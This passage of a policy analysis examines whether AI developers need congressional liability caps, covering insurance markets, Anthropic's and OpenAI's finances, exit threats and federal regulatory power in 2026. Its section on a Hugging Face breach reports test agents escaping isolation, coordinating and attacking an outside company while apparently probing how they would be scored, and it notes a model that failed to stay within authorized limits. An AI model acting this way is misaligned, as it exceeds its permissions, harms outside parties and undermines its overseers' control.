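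This protection has exceptions. The main developers promise to pay if a customer is sued for copyright infringement over a model's output, and Sellers notes that Anthropic has disclosed indemnities with no upper limit. The contracts also don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the families of those who would die if an AI system shut down a power grid. A developer's largest uninsured exposure probably comes from people who don't use its products.

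### Will an insurance market develop?

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they point out that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning it, and that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of AI-specific cover. They expect AI insurance to grow like cyber insurance, which began the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

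They also recommend dealing with AI liability one category at a time, since a problem with insuring one kind of claim needn't affect the others. This approach suits the very different losses listed above. For example, bodily injuries caused by a delivery robot are a lot like those caused by a van, and insurers already know how to price cover for van accidents.

For businesses that use AI, their prediction seems likely to be right, because insurers have a product to sell and customers want it. Over two-thirds of the firms in the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10 percent more for insurance that covered generative AI. But respondents didn't have to pay the premium, and the researchers themselves found the figure surprisingly high and advised caution.

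The comparison with cyber insurance is less reassuring for developers. The $16.6 billion figure is for a whole market with many customers, so it doesn't show that one company could buy even $1 billion of cover. CSIS estimates that the market took about 20 years to mature, and developers that want protection from Congress are unlikely to wait that long. Insurers still worry about a single cyberattack that hits thousands of their customers at once.

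The first condition therefore holds for frontier developers. The largest reported policy covers a fifth of what one developer has already paid to settle a single dispute, and insurers and developers both say catastrophe cover isn't available. The condition doesn't currently hold for most businesses that use AI. If Congress wanted to help developers because of an insurance shortage, it would have much stronger evidence of a shortage among frontier developers than in the rest of the market.

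### Is there a WASH-740 for AI?

WASH-740, the 1957 reactor study, gave both sides of the nuclear debate an official worst-case estimate. People debating AI cite several large dollar figures, but none serves as an official worst-case estimate for both sides.

The most common legal threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage, which Anthropic's draft bill uses alongside 50 casualties. Other proposals use 100 casualties. These thresholds define the smallest disaster that counts as catastrophic, whereas WASH-740 tried to estimate how much damage the worst reactor accident could cause.

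A legislator who sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 casualties instead of 50 makes the law apply to fewer incidents, but isn't claiming that AI is twice as dangerous. Insurers, by contrast, use "catastrophe" for unlikely events that cost roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more, as Trout and colleagues explain.

A second figure comes from insurers specializing in AI, who put the liability that the biggest AI companies are building up at "tens—if not hundreds—of billions of dollars", according to Hindustan Times. These insurers sell protection against that liability. Their estimate also covers a tenfold range, and seems to describe the total of many lawsuits rather than the cost of one accident.

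Trout and colleagues offer the closest thing to a disaster scenario. They suggest that an AI disaster causing about $100 billion in direct damage could reduce US output by several trillion dollars over five years. In their account, insurers would suddenly stop covering AI, businesses would stop adopting it, investors would pull out and the public would demand tighter regulation. They compare this with the months after the September 11 attacks, when terrorism insurance disappeared and construction projects stalled until the government stepped in.

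This scenario assumes that an AI disaster does $100 billion in damage, then considers what might happen to the economy. The trillions come from the reaction afterward. WASH-740, by contrast, estimated the damage from a reactor accident itself. A comparable AI study might start with a particular model's ability to break into computers, then estimate how many hospitals or power companies it could disable and for how long.

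AIUC does explain its estimate that the United States could lose roughly $200 billion if insurers fail to support AI. It started with an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise US output by up to 5.4 percent over ten years. The IMF's model scores how well prepared each country is for AI. AIUC lowered the American score and assumed that the economic gain would shrink by the same proportion. With output of about $36.6 trillion at the end of the decade, the IMF's full gain would be nearly $2 trillion, so AIUC is saying that about a tenth of it depends on insurance. The $200 billion is an estimate of growth that might not happen, not of damage.

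Trout and colleagues recommend that modeling firms develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, and that bodies such as the US Federal Insurance Office and Lloyd's of London commission them. This suggests that insurers do not yet have an official estimate they trust.

### What the Hugging Face breach adds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test would be scored.

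This attack makes some of the insurers' fears more concrete. Hugging Face was an outside company, the kind of victim that a developer's customer contracts don't deal with. The failures weren't independent, since hundreds of agents took part in the same attack. OpenAI would also have trouble blaming a criminal user, because it was running the test itself.

But an insurer can learn very little from the breach about the size of a worst-case loss. METR counted agents and messages, and neither count converts to dollars in any obvious way. One agent that shut down a hospital could do far more damage than a thousand that stole test answers. The attack also had one main target and didn't produce the thousands of simultaneous claims that Kalinich described, though it does make it easier to imagine how an AI system could.

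Even a full account of the financial damage would describe only one incident. Reactor experts had the same difficulty in 1957, but they could calculate from physics what a larger accident might do. Nobody has an equally reliable way to calculate what a population of AI agents would do, particularly when the agents may try things their developers didn't expect.

The second condition isn't met because no public body has published a worst-case figure for AI that both sides accept. Serious people disagree about whether the worst plausible outcome is an expensive cyberattack or, as some experts cited by Trout and colleagues warn, human extinction. These outcomes differ too much in scale for a single liability cap to suit both.

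Congress could still choose an amount without basing it on a loss estimate, as it did for the nuclear indemnity. But WASH-740 gave legislators a damage estimate before they voted, so they could see how much of the losses from a very bad accident their cap would leave unpaid. If Congress set a cap for AI today, it would have no such estimate of the compensation victims could lose.

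## AI developers' finances and whether they could credibly threaten to stop

The third condition depends on how expected claims compare with what a product earns. In the early 1980s the makers of the DTP vaccine had good reason to stop selling it, because liability per dose came to several times the old price. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so outsiders can now check whether a leading AI developer is in a similar position.

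### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). After the costs of running the business, it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, a margin of about minus 3 percent. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and high prices, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. By its own adjusted measure, its margin was positive 15 percent, according to *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (The Tribune, 2026).

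The models that Anthropic already sells earn much more than these results suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that in the first half of the year, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run Claude for customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Most of its computing went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic could probably report large profits for a while if it stopped developing new models, though customers would presumably leave once a competitor had a better one.

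The prospectus also reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which about $94 billion came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends a company $1 billion on these terms and the company's value then triples, the investor can claim shares now worth $3 billion. The company may then have to record a $2 billion loss, although it has paid nobody anything. The new shares dilute those of existing shareholders, but the company has as much money as before.

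Anthropic has spent little of what investors gave it. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a close reading of its prospectus in the newsletter thezvi. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

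The share sale then raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A private share sale raised another $26 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The company's proceeds from both sales, plus the cash and investments it held at the end of September, total about $237 billion, before fees and any spending since.

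OpenAI is in a weaker position. It lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which cites reports of an investor presentation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI hopes to list its own shares in 2027.

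| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating margin | About −3% | About −109% |
| Funds at the end of September | About $132 billion | More than $130 billion |
| Computing commitments | $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045 | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
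| Valuation | $1.5 trillion at the offering price | $1.25 trillion in its latest financing |

OpenAI's losses don't satisfy the third condition, because they come from its spending on growth, and protection from lawsuits would do little to reduce a loss of that size. Reactor builders weren't making a profit from nuclear power in 1957 either, but they had other businesses to return to. If OpenAI stopped, it would give up a business that investors value at more than a trillion dollars.

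### Contracts that continue after the business stops

A company normally saves its operating costs when it shuts down. Frontier developers would save less than most, because they have committed years in advance to paying for computing.

In September, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners over a decade. About 80 percent of it, or roughly $414 billion, was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's computing than it promised to buy, it must pay the difference.

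By November 10 the total had grown to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion was due within a year of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The 80 percent figure applies only to the earlier total. The fixed share of the new total may differ because some of the additions are with SpaceX's AI unit, whose contracts Anthropic could, as of September, largely cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that don't specify an amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

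If Anthropic shut down, the $414 billion alone would exceed its roughly $237 billion in funds by $177 billion. The shortfall would probably be smaller in practice, because computing is scarce and suppliers could rent much of it to others. Suppliers might also settle for less. But much of the money Anthropic was trying to protect from lawsuits would still go to them. Vaccine makers had no comparable obligations to suppliers when they stopped making DTP.

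Anthropic is committed to paying billions for compute, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company therefore needs its revenue to keep growing, and even a temporary shutdown to pressure Congress could send its customers to competitors.

### How much a lawsuit can take

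A company that owes damages *L* and has assets *A* pays whichever is smaller. Its expected loss is therefore E[min(*L*, *A*)], where E is the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and courts would hold it liable for the full amount. If it had $131 billion in assets, close to what Anthropic held before its share sale, it could lose at most that amount, so its expected loss would be $131 million a year. With $1 trillion in assets, its expected loss would be $1 billion a year. A liability cap of $10 billion would reduce both figures to $10 million.

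| Company's assets | Expected yearly loss without a cap | With a $10 billion cap | Yearly saving | Saving as a share of $68 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $131 billion | $131 million | $10 million | $121 million | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $10 million | $990 million | 1.5% |

The last column uses Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. At that rate, the smaller company's saving equals about 16 hours of revenue, and the larger company's equals a little over five days. Liability for the DTP vaccine took 30 to 40 percent of sales even after the price had risen twentyfold. For the company with $131 billion to reach 30 percent, its chance of a ruinous disaster would have to be about 15 percent a year, and few people would want Congress to help a company that dangerous stay in business.

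The 0.1 percent probability is made up, and nobody has a reliable number to replace it. But the conclusion would hold even if the probability were ten times higher, which would raise the smaller company's saving to just under 2 percent of revenue. Frequent smaller claims could matter more. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement was equal to about eight days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Several settlements of that size every year would be a real cost, but a cap on liability for catastrophes wouldn't reduce it.

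Shareholders could lose more than the company's cash. Anthropic's shares were worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price, and a bankrupting lawsuit could make them worthless. Counting that loss would put the company in the table's second row. But most of the $1.5 trillion comes from profits that investors expect Anthropic to earn later, and the company would also destroy that value by quitting.

Without a cap, the smaller company could pay victims about 13 cents for each dollar of damage. With the cap, it would pay one cent, so victims could collect $121 billion less.

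Judgment-proof developers already have too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, a problem that the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. Suppose a new safety measure would halve the yearly chance of disaster. It would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year but save the smaller company only about $65 million without a liability cap and $5 million with one. A company concerned only with money would reject the measure if it cost $100 million, although the public would gain five times that. With the cap, it would reject the measure even at $10 million.

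Raising money reduces this problem a little. If the hypothetical company had $237 billion, its expected loss would rise to $237 million a year because victims could collect more. Anthropic's share sale therefore gave it slightly more reason both to want a liability cap and to be careful.

### Companies with other businesses to protect

A company with only one business has little to gain by quitting, because it would certainly lose that business to avoid a lawsuit that might take everything. It would keep only the money left after paying its creditors. In the hypothetical case, the smaller company would be better off quitting only if another year in AI was worth less than $131 million to it. By comparison, Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $2.5 billion in the third quarter alone.

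The calculation is different for Google because its parent, Alphabet, also owns a search engine, YouTube and a large cloud business. An AI disaster could put all of these at risk, and Alphabet would keep them if it stopped developing AI. In the invented case, a parent with $1 trillion in other assets would quit if its AI business was worth less than $1 billion a year. It would still quit only if its AI business was disappointing, but it would do so sooner than a company with no other assets.

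This fits the earlier cases. Like the reactor builders, Wyeth and Lederle had other businesses to rely on. Wyeth belonged to American Home Products and Lederle to American Cyanamid when they were deciding whether to keep making the DTP vaccine. Cessna kept making business jets after it stopped making small piston planes, while Piper, which depended on light aircraft, went bankrupt.

Google could also stop training its own frontier models and keep making money from AI as a supplier and investor. Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), and Google bought some of the shares in Anthropic's private sale. Victims might sue suppliers too, so Google would want liability channeled away from them.

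There are strong reasons to doubt that Alphabet would stop developing AI. Google has built its Gemini models into search and its other products, so they help protect the businesses that a lawsuit might threaten. If AI systems are replacing search engines, giving up AI development could cost Alphabet more than any plausible expected liability. Alphabet's threat to stop would be more credible than Anthropic's, which would have little credibility.

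A subsidiary might remove the difference between the two. Suppose Alphabet moved AI development into a separate company with $20 billion in assets. American courts normally treat a subsidiary as a separate debtor, so Alphabet's expected loss in this hypothetical would fall from $1 billion a year to $20 million. Alphabet would then have little reason to stop developing AI and little need for a liability cap.

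A subsidiary shields its parent from liability only if the two companies are really separate. Courts can make a parent pay if it used the subsidiary for fraud or ignored the line between the two companies, and a parent is always responsible for its own conduct. The Supreme Court explained both rules in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about pollution at a chemical plant. Alphabet would have trouble staying out of a lawsuit if Google's engineers helped train the model, Google's data centers ran it and Google's search engine delivered the harmful answer.

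A subsidiary that did all of this for itself would be safer for Alphabet but much less useful. Suppliers might also refuse to sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars with a company that had only $20 billion, unless Alphabet guaranteed payment. That guarantee would cover only the suppliers, so the subsidiary could still shield Alphabet from accident victims' claims. A subsidiary therefore reduces the difference between Google and Anthropic, but probably can't eliminate it while Gemini is part of Google's main products.

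### Leaving one state or country

A developer that can't afford to shut down might still threaten to leave one jurisdiction. In May 2023, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with duties for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed.

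That dispute was about regulation, but the EU has since created something closer to a test of liability by revising its product liability law in 2024 to cover software, including AI. Under the new rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. The revision also ended countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept selling in Europe after the EU adopted the revision.

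OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in the spring of 2023 after the data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The company made most of the concessions in the dispute. It gave users more information about their data and added an age check, and service returned about four weeks after the withdrawal.

American states have received similar warnings. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a safety and liability bill for the largest models, arguing in part that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He mentioned California's leading position in AI, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost and did not sufficiently account for how people used them. The warning may have contributed to the veto, but it was one of many objections.

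Moving its headquarters would do little to reduce a developer's liability. If a chatbot made in Texas injures someone in Los Angeles, the victim can usually still sue in California. To avoid such suits, the developer would have to stop serving Californians and lose some of its best customers. Even then, victims of a disaster that crossed state lines, such as an epidemic, could sue where the company was incorporated or had its headquarters.

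While California's attorney general was reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure in 2025, newspapers reported that the company's executives had discussed leaving the state. After the attorney general agreed to the plan that October, Altman said he had told the attorney general that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave if the state sued.

The best example of a withdrawal that worked comes from social media. In February 2021 Facebook, now part of Meta, blocked news in Australia over a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It lifted the block within about a week, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Meta also blocked news in Canada in August 2023, but Canada kept its law and the block was still in place two years later. Meta could do this because news earned it little and it could keep running the rest of Facebook. If the disputed product is the model itself, an AI developer would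 have to withdraw a more important part of its business.

### Holding back a product

Developers can more easily withhold one model or exclude one group of users than stop altogether. In 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release a new model that could interpret images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Its main concern was European privacy law, which made it uncertain whether Meta could train on users' posts. Meta kept releasing other models in Europe, so Europeans went without one product for a time but still had access to AI.

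Lawsuits seem to have contributed to one partial exit. In November 2025 Character Technologies stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then the mother in *Garcia* and other families had sued it over harm to their children. The company cited questions from regulators and news reports about how teenagers used the product.

This comes closer to the DTP withdrawals than anything OpenAI or Anthropic has done, but it had the opposite effect on the case for legal protection. Withdrawing a product can help a company obtain a liability bargain only if the public misses the product. Parents feared a vaccine shortage, but many presumably welcomed the loss of a chatbot they considered dangerous to their children and saw it as evidence that lawsuits were working.

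### China, investors and business customers

Companies can also warn that liability will hurt the country without threatening to do anything themselves. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use copyrighted material freely and American ones could not, the race for AI was effectively over. OpenAI wanted protection from copyright claims, a form of liability relief. The White House's AI plan, published in July, left copyright out, and Anthropic settled its copyright case that September.

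The argument about China doesn't depend on poor earnings, so it suits rich companies better than an exit threat does. But it requires evidence that liability would slow the companies down. A cost of 0.2 percent of revenue, as in the invented case, is very unlikely to decide a race between countries. Copyright is a stronger example because a court could stop a developer from using data it needs, and money alone might not solve that.

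Investors, unlike the companies, could perhaps refuse to pay for AI development without a liability cap. Anthropic's share sale is the best available test of whether they would, since its prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range the company had first suggested. The buyers in its private sale included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which all have other businesses to protect.

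This isn't surprising, because shareholders' own liability is capped. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose at most $10,000, however much damage the company does. The Korea Times reports that investors have worried mainly about whether AI companies' revenue will ever justify the spending on data centers. OpenAI recently reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. Hindustan Times links investors' concern to the company's finances and doesn't mention lawsuits.

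Business customers have more reason to worry, since some of their insurers have begun to exclude AI. If enough of them refused to buy AI systems without cover, developers would lose revenue and could ask Congress for help on their customers' behalf. So far, though, they seem to be buying more. By the end of September, Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The company said demand exceeded its computing capacity.

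Some cautious firms may have avoided AI without anyone noticing, and most businesses still have insurance cover under older policies. Demand could also fall quickly after a large uninsured loss, because customers can cancel at short notice. That would hurt developers, but they would probably offer customers better indemnities before they stopped selling AI.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused more training and canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably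 stayed within its authorized limits in tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

The companies attributed these decisions to safety and didn't ask for legal protection as a condition of resuming. Outsiders can't fully separate safety from legal motives, because avoiding an accident also avoids a lawsuit. But a liability cap wouldn't have fixed the problem OpenAI described. The company said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

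The pauses also cost much less than leaving the business would have. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and its revenue rose by about half in the quarter that included the August pause. A longer pause would cost more, particularly if competitors kept going. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. On the day of the listing, though, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and said that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure."

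Anthropic might stop for safety reasons even when stopping was financially irrational. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, which would make it hard for other shareholders to overrule them. A sincere threat from the founders to stop for safety reasons could be credible, but Congress couldn't address it by limiting the company's liability to victims.

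## What governments need from AI and which regulators they have

If a frontier developer did stop, the government's loss would depend on how much it needed that company's models. In the nuclear and vaccine cases, governments showed their need by spending public money on reactors and requiring vaccination for school. American officials talk about AI in even grander terms, but they have made fewer commitments of that kind.

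### What Washington has committed

An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". That July, the White House's AI Action Plan listed more than 90 steps for federal agencies, including faster permits for data centers, exports of American AI to allies and wider military use of AI. Most of these steps help the industry by removing obstacles. Private companies still pay for nearly all the data centers.

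Officials usually justify this support by pointing to China. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Joni Ernst of Iowa said the country had to keep innovating to avoid falling behind China, and Rick Scott of Florida made a similar point, according to MeriTalk. But at the same hearing, Josh Hawley of Missouri said he wanted companies to pay when AI agents they had recklessly designed caused damage. All three are Republicans, so the argument about China evidently hasn't convinced everyone in their party that developers need legal protection.

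Purchases are better evidence of what governments need from AI than speeches are. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would be slightly more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached a year later. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. These sums are small compared with the public money that went into early reactors, although the government can come to depend on a product even if it pays little for it.

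The fourth condition is only partly met, because the United States has committed itself to having advanced AI but not to having any particular product. No American law requires anyone to use a frontier model, whereas parents would have been unable to obey vaccination laws if Lederle had stopped making DTP vaccine in 1985. If a chatbot disappeared, its users would be annoyed and some businesses would lose money, but most could switch to a competitor within days.

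### Does the government need a particular company?

The argument about China supports the view that the government needs American developers as a group. If one company left and the others kept going, the country would be unlikely to lose the race. Developers could use this argument as a threat only if all of them would stop, as McCune predicted in 1957 that the reactor suppliers would. They would also have to decide separately, because an agreement among competitors to withdraw their products could break antitrust law.

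Treasury Secretary Bessent has suggested another way to depend less on the big developers. At the hearing where he opposed a liability exemption, he called for more American open-source models to "push back against China," FedScoop reported. Anyone can download and run such a model, so the government could keep using it even if its developer stopped work, though it would gradually fall behind newer models.

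The best evidence on whether Washington needs a particular company comes from its two disputes with Anthropic in 2026.

The first dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of Claude. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a term normally reserved for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to prioritize defense orders. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

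Hegseth chose the label, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon still needed months to phase out Claude, a disruption the government chose to accept.

Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate supply chain risk designation, made under a different rule, by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest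 of the government.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered necessary. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions, but they said the label depended on what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons. By that reasoning, any developer that threatened to withdraw its model over liability would give the Pentagon another reason to replace it.

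The second dispute concerned export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. On June 12, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block access to that model and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. It said the government had described only one narrow way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

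The administration disagreed. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official said Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had led to the controls. Commerce lifted them on June 30 after a review, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had kept one of the country's leading models off the market for 18 days during what it calls a race.

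These disputes involve one administration and a company it had quarreled with, so they may be weak evidence of how Washington would treat a developer it liked. A threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests that officials badly wanted Claude. But a government willing to remove a company's best product over a suspected flaw is unlikely to be alarmed if the company offers to withdraw it.

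Anthropic didn't need the government much either. Its revenue kept growing rapidly despite the loss of Pentagon business. By contrast, General Electric and the Atomic Energy Commission were each much less likely to get what they wanted without the other.

Washington may briefly depend on a particular developer when that company's model can do something no other can. Bessent told the House committee that the Treasury had been "working on safety nonstop" since the release of Mythos, which finds software flaws unusually well. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of the country's cryptography in December, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. In both cases, the government needed early warning of what new models could do. A developer could withhold some of that information without closing its business,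 although threatening to do so would be hard to defend in public.

### China's use of insurance

China has committed itself to advanced technology in a different way, by asking insurers to carry more of the risk. In March 2026 four government agencies published 20 measures to expand "sci-tech insurance". This insurance provided about 8 trillion yuan ($1.16 trillion) of cover in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to boost high-quality development of sci-tech insurance* (2026). That figure includes technology of every kind and measures the amount insured rather than claims paid.

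CSIS reports that the guidelines name AI as a priority and call for special reserves to support insurance in the chosen fields, starting in three pilot regions. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells policies that cover intellectual property infringement, misuse of a person's likeness and reputational damage caused by generative AI. Trivium China's *MoST calls on insurance industry to support innovation* (2026) interprets the guidelines as an attempt to share the possible losses of companies, investors and early customers so that they will take more risks.

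Chinese insurers are also forming pools, as American insurers did for reactors in 1956. According to *共保体加速落地* (薛, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial press, groups of insurers have begun to share risks in commercial space, AI and biomedicine. In July, 22 insurers, reinsurers and brokers formed one such pool in Guangdong province to cover the space industry, because a single insurer would struggle to carry the risk. The provincial financial regulator directed the effort.

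This policy could speed up adoption without taking anything away from injured people, because it helps a business pay claims rather than reducing the claims it has to pay, as a liability cap does. The Chinese guidelines are better evidence for expanding insurance than for a cap, which American supporters sometimes defend by arguing that China will win if lawsuits slow developers down. The guidelines also don't seem to address catastrophes. PICC's policies cover much the same kinds of dispute that specialist American insurers will cover.

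CSIS contrasts this with American states, which have approved AI exclusions, and concludes that China is using insurance to speed adoption while the United States lets insurers slow it. That may exaggerate the difference, since most American businesses probably still have some cover under older policies. Chinese insurers also face less risk from lawsuits, as CSIS acknowledges, so the state can more easily tell them to be generous.

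### What federal agencies can make a developer do

The United States has no federal agency that licenses frontier models. The closest it has to an inspector is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models for dangerous abilities under voluntary agreements with developers. If a developer refuses, CAISI can't demand the model, fine the company or delay the release.

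In early June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review in which the government could examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Ten days later Commerce issued its order against Anthropic. Other developers may well have concluded that skipping the voluntary review was risky. This could be why Hashim and colleagues describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, release only after government approval, although the June order doesn't require approval.

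Export controls are the strongest federal power that officials have used on an AI model. The Commerce Department now treats the most advanced models much like other dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*. But export control law concerns foreign access. It gives Commerce no general authority to inspect a developer's safety work, and it might not apply to a dangerous model that only American employees used.

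The order against Anthropic also shows how little process the law requires. The company said the letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the national security concern. A regulator that can act this fast could be valuable in an emergency, but it is less useful as one side of a bargain, because a company can't tell what it must do to keep its product on the market.

On September 29 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government auditor or specify how to test models. Trump has called it "morally binding",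 which means nobody can enforce it in court.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes, but they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

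Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has since told developers to hire their outside auditors by December 31. A company that ignored the deadline would embarrass itself and might lose government business. What happened to Anthropic in June may also deter companies from ignoring it. These pressures may work well for a while, but they depend on what the president wants, and a later administration could drop them without asking Congress.

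The task force has a conflict of interest similar to the one in nuclear regulation in 1957. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary building its incident-reporting system, works for a department that buys frontier models and has fought a developer over their use. A company might hesitate to report every failure to a department that is its customer or its opponent in court.

### State laws and the European Commission

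States have imposed enforceable duties on AI developers. California's law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report such dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

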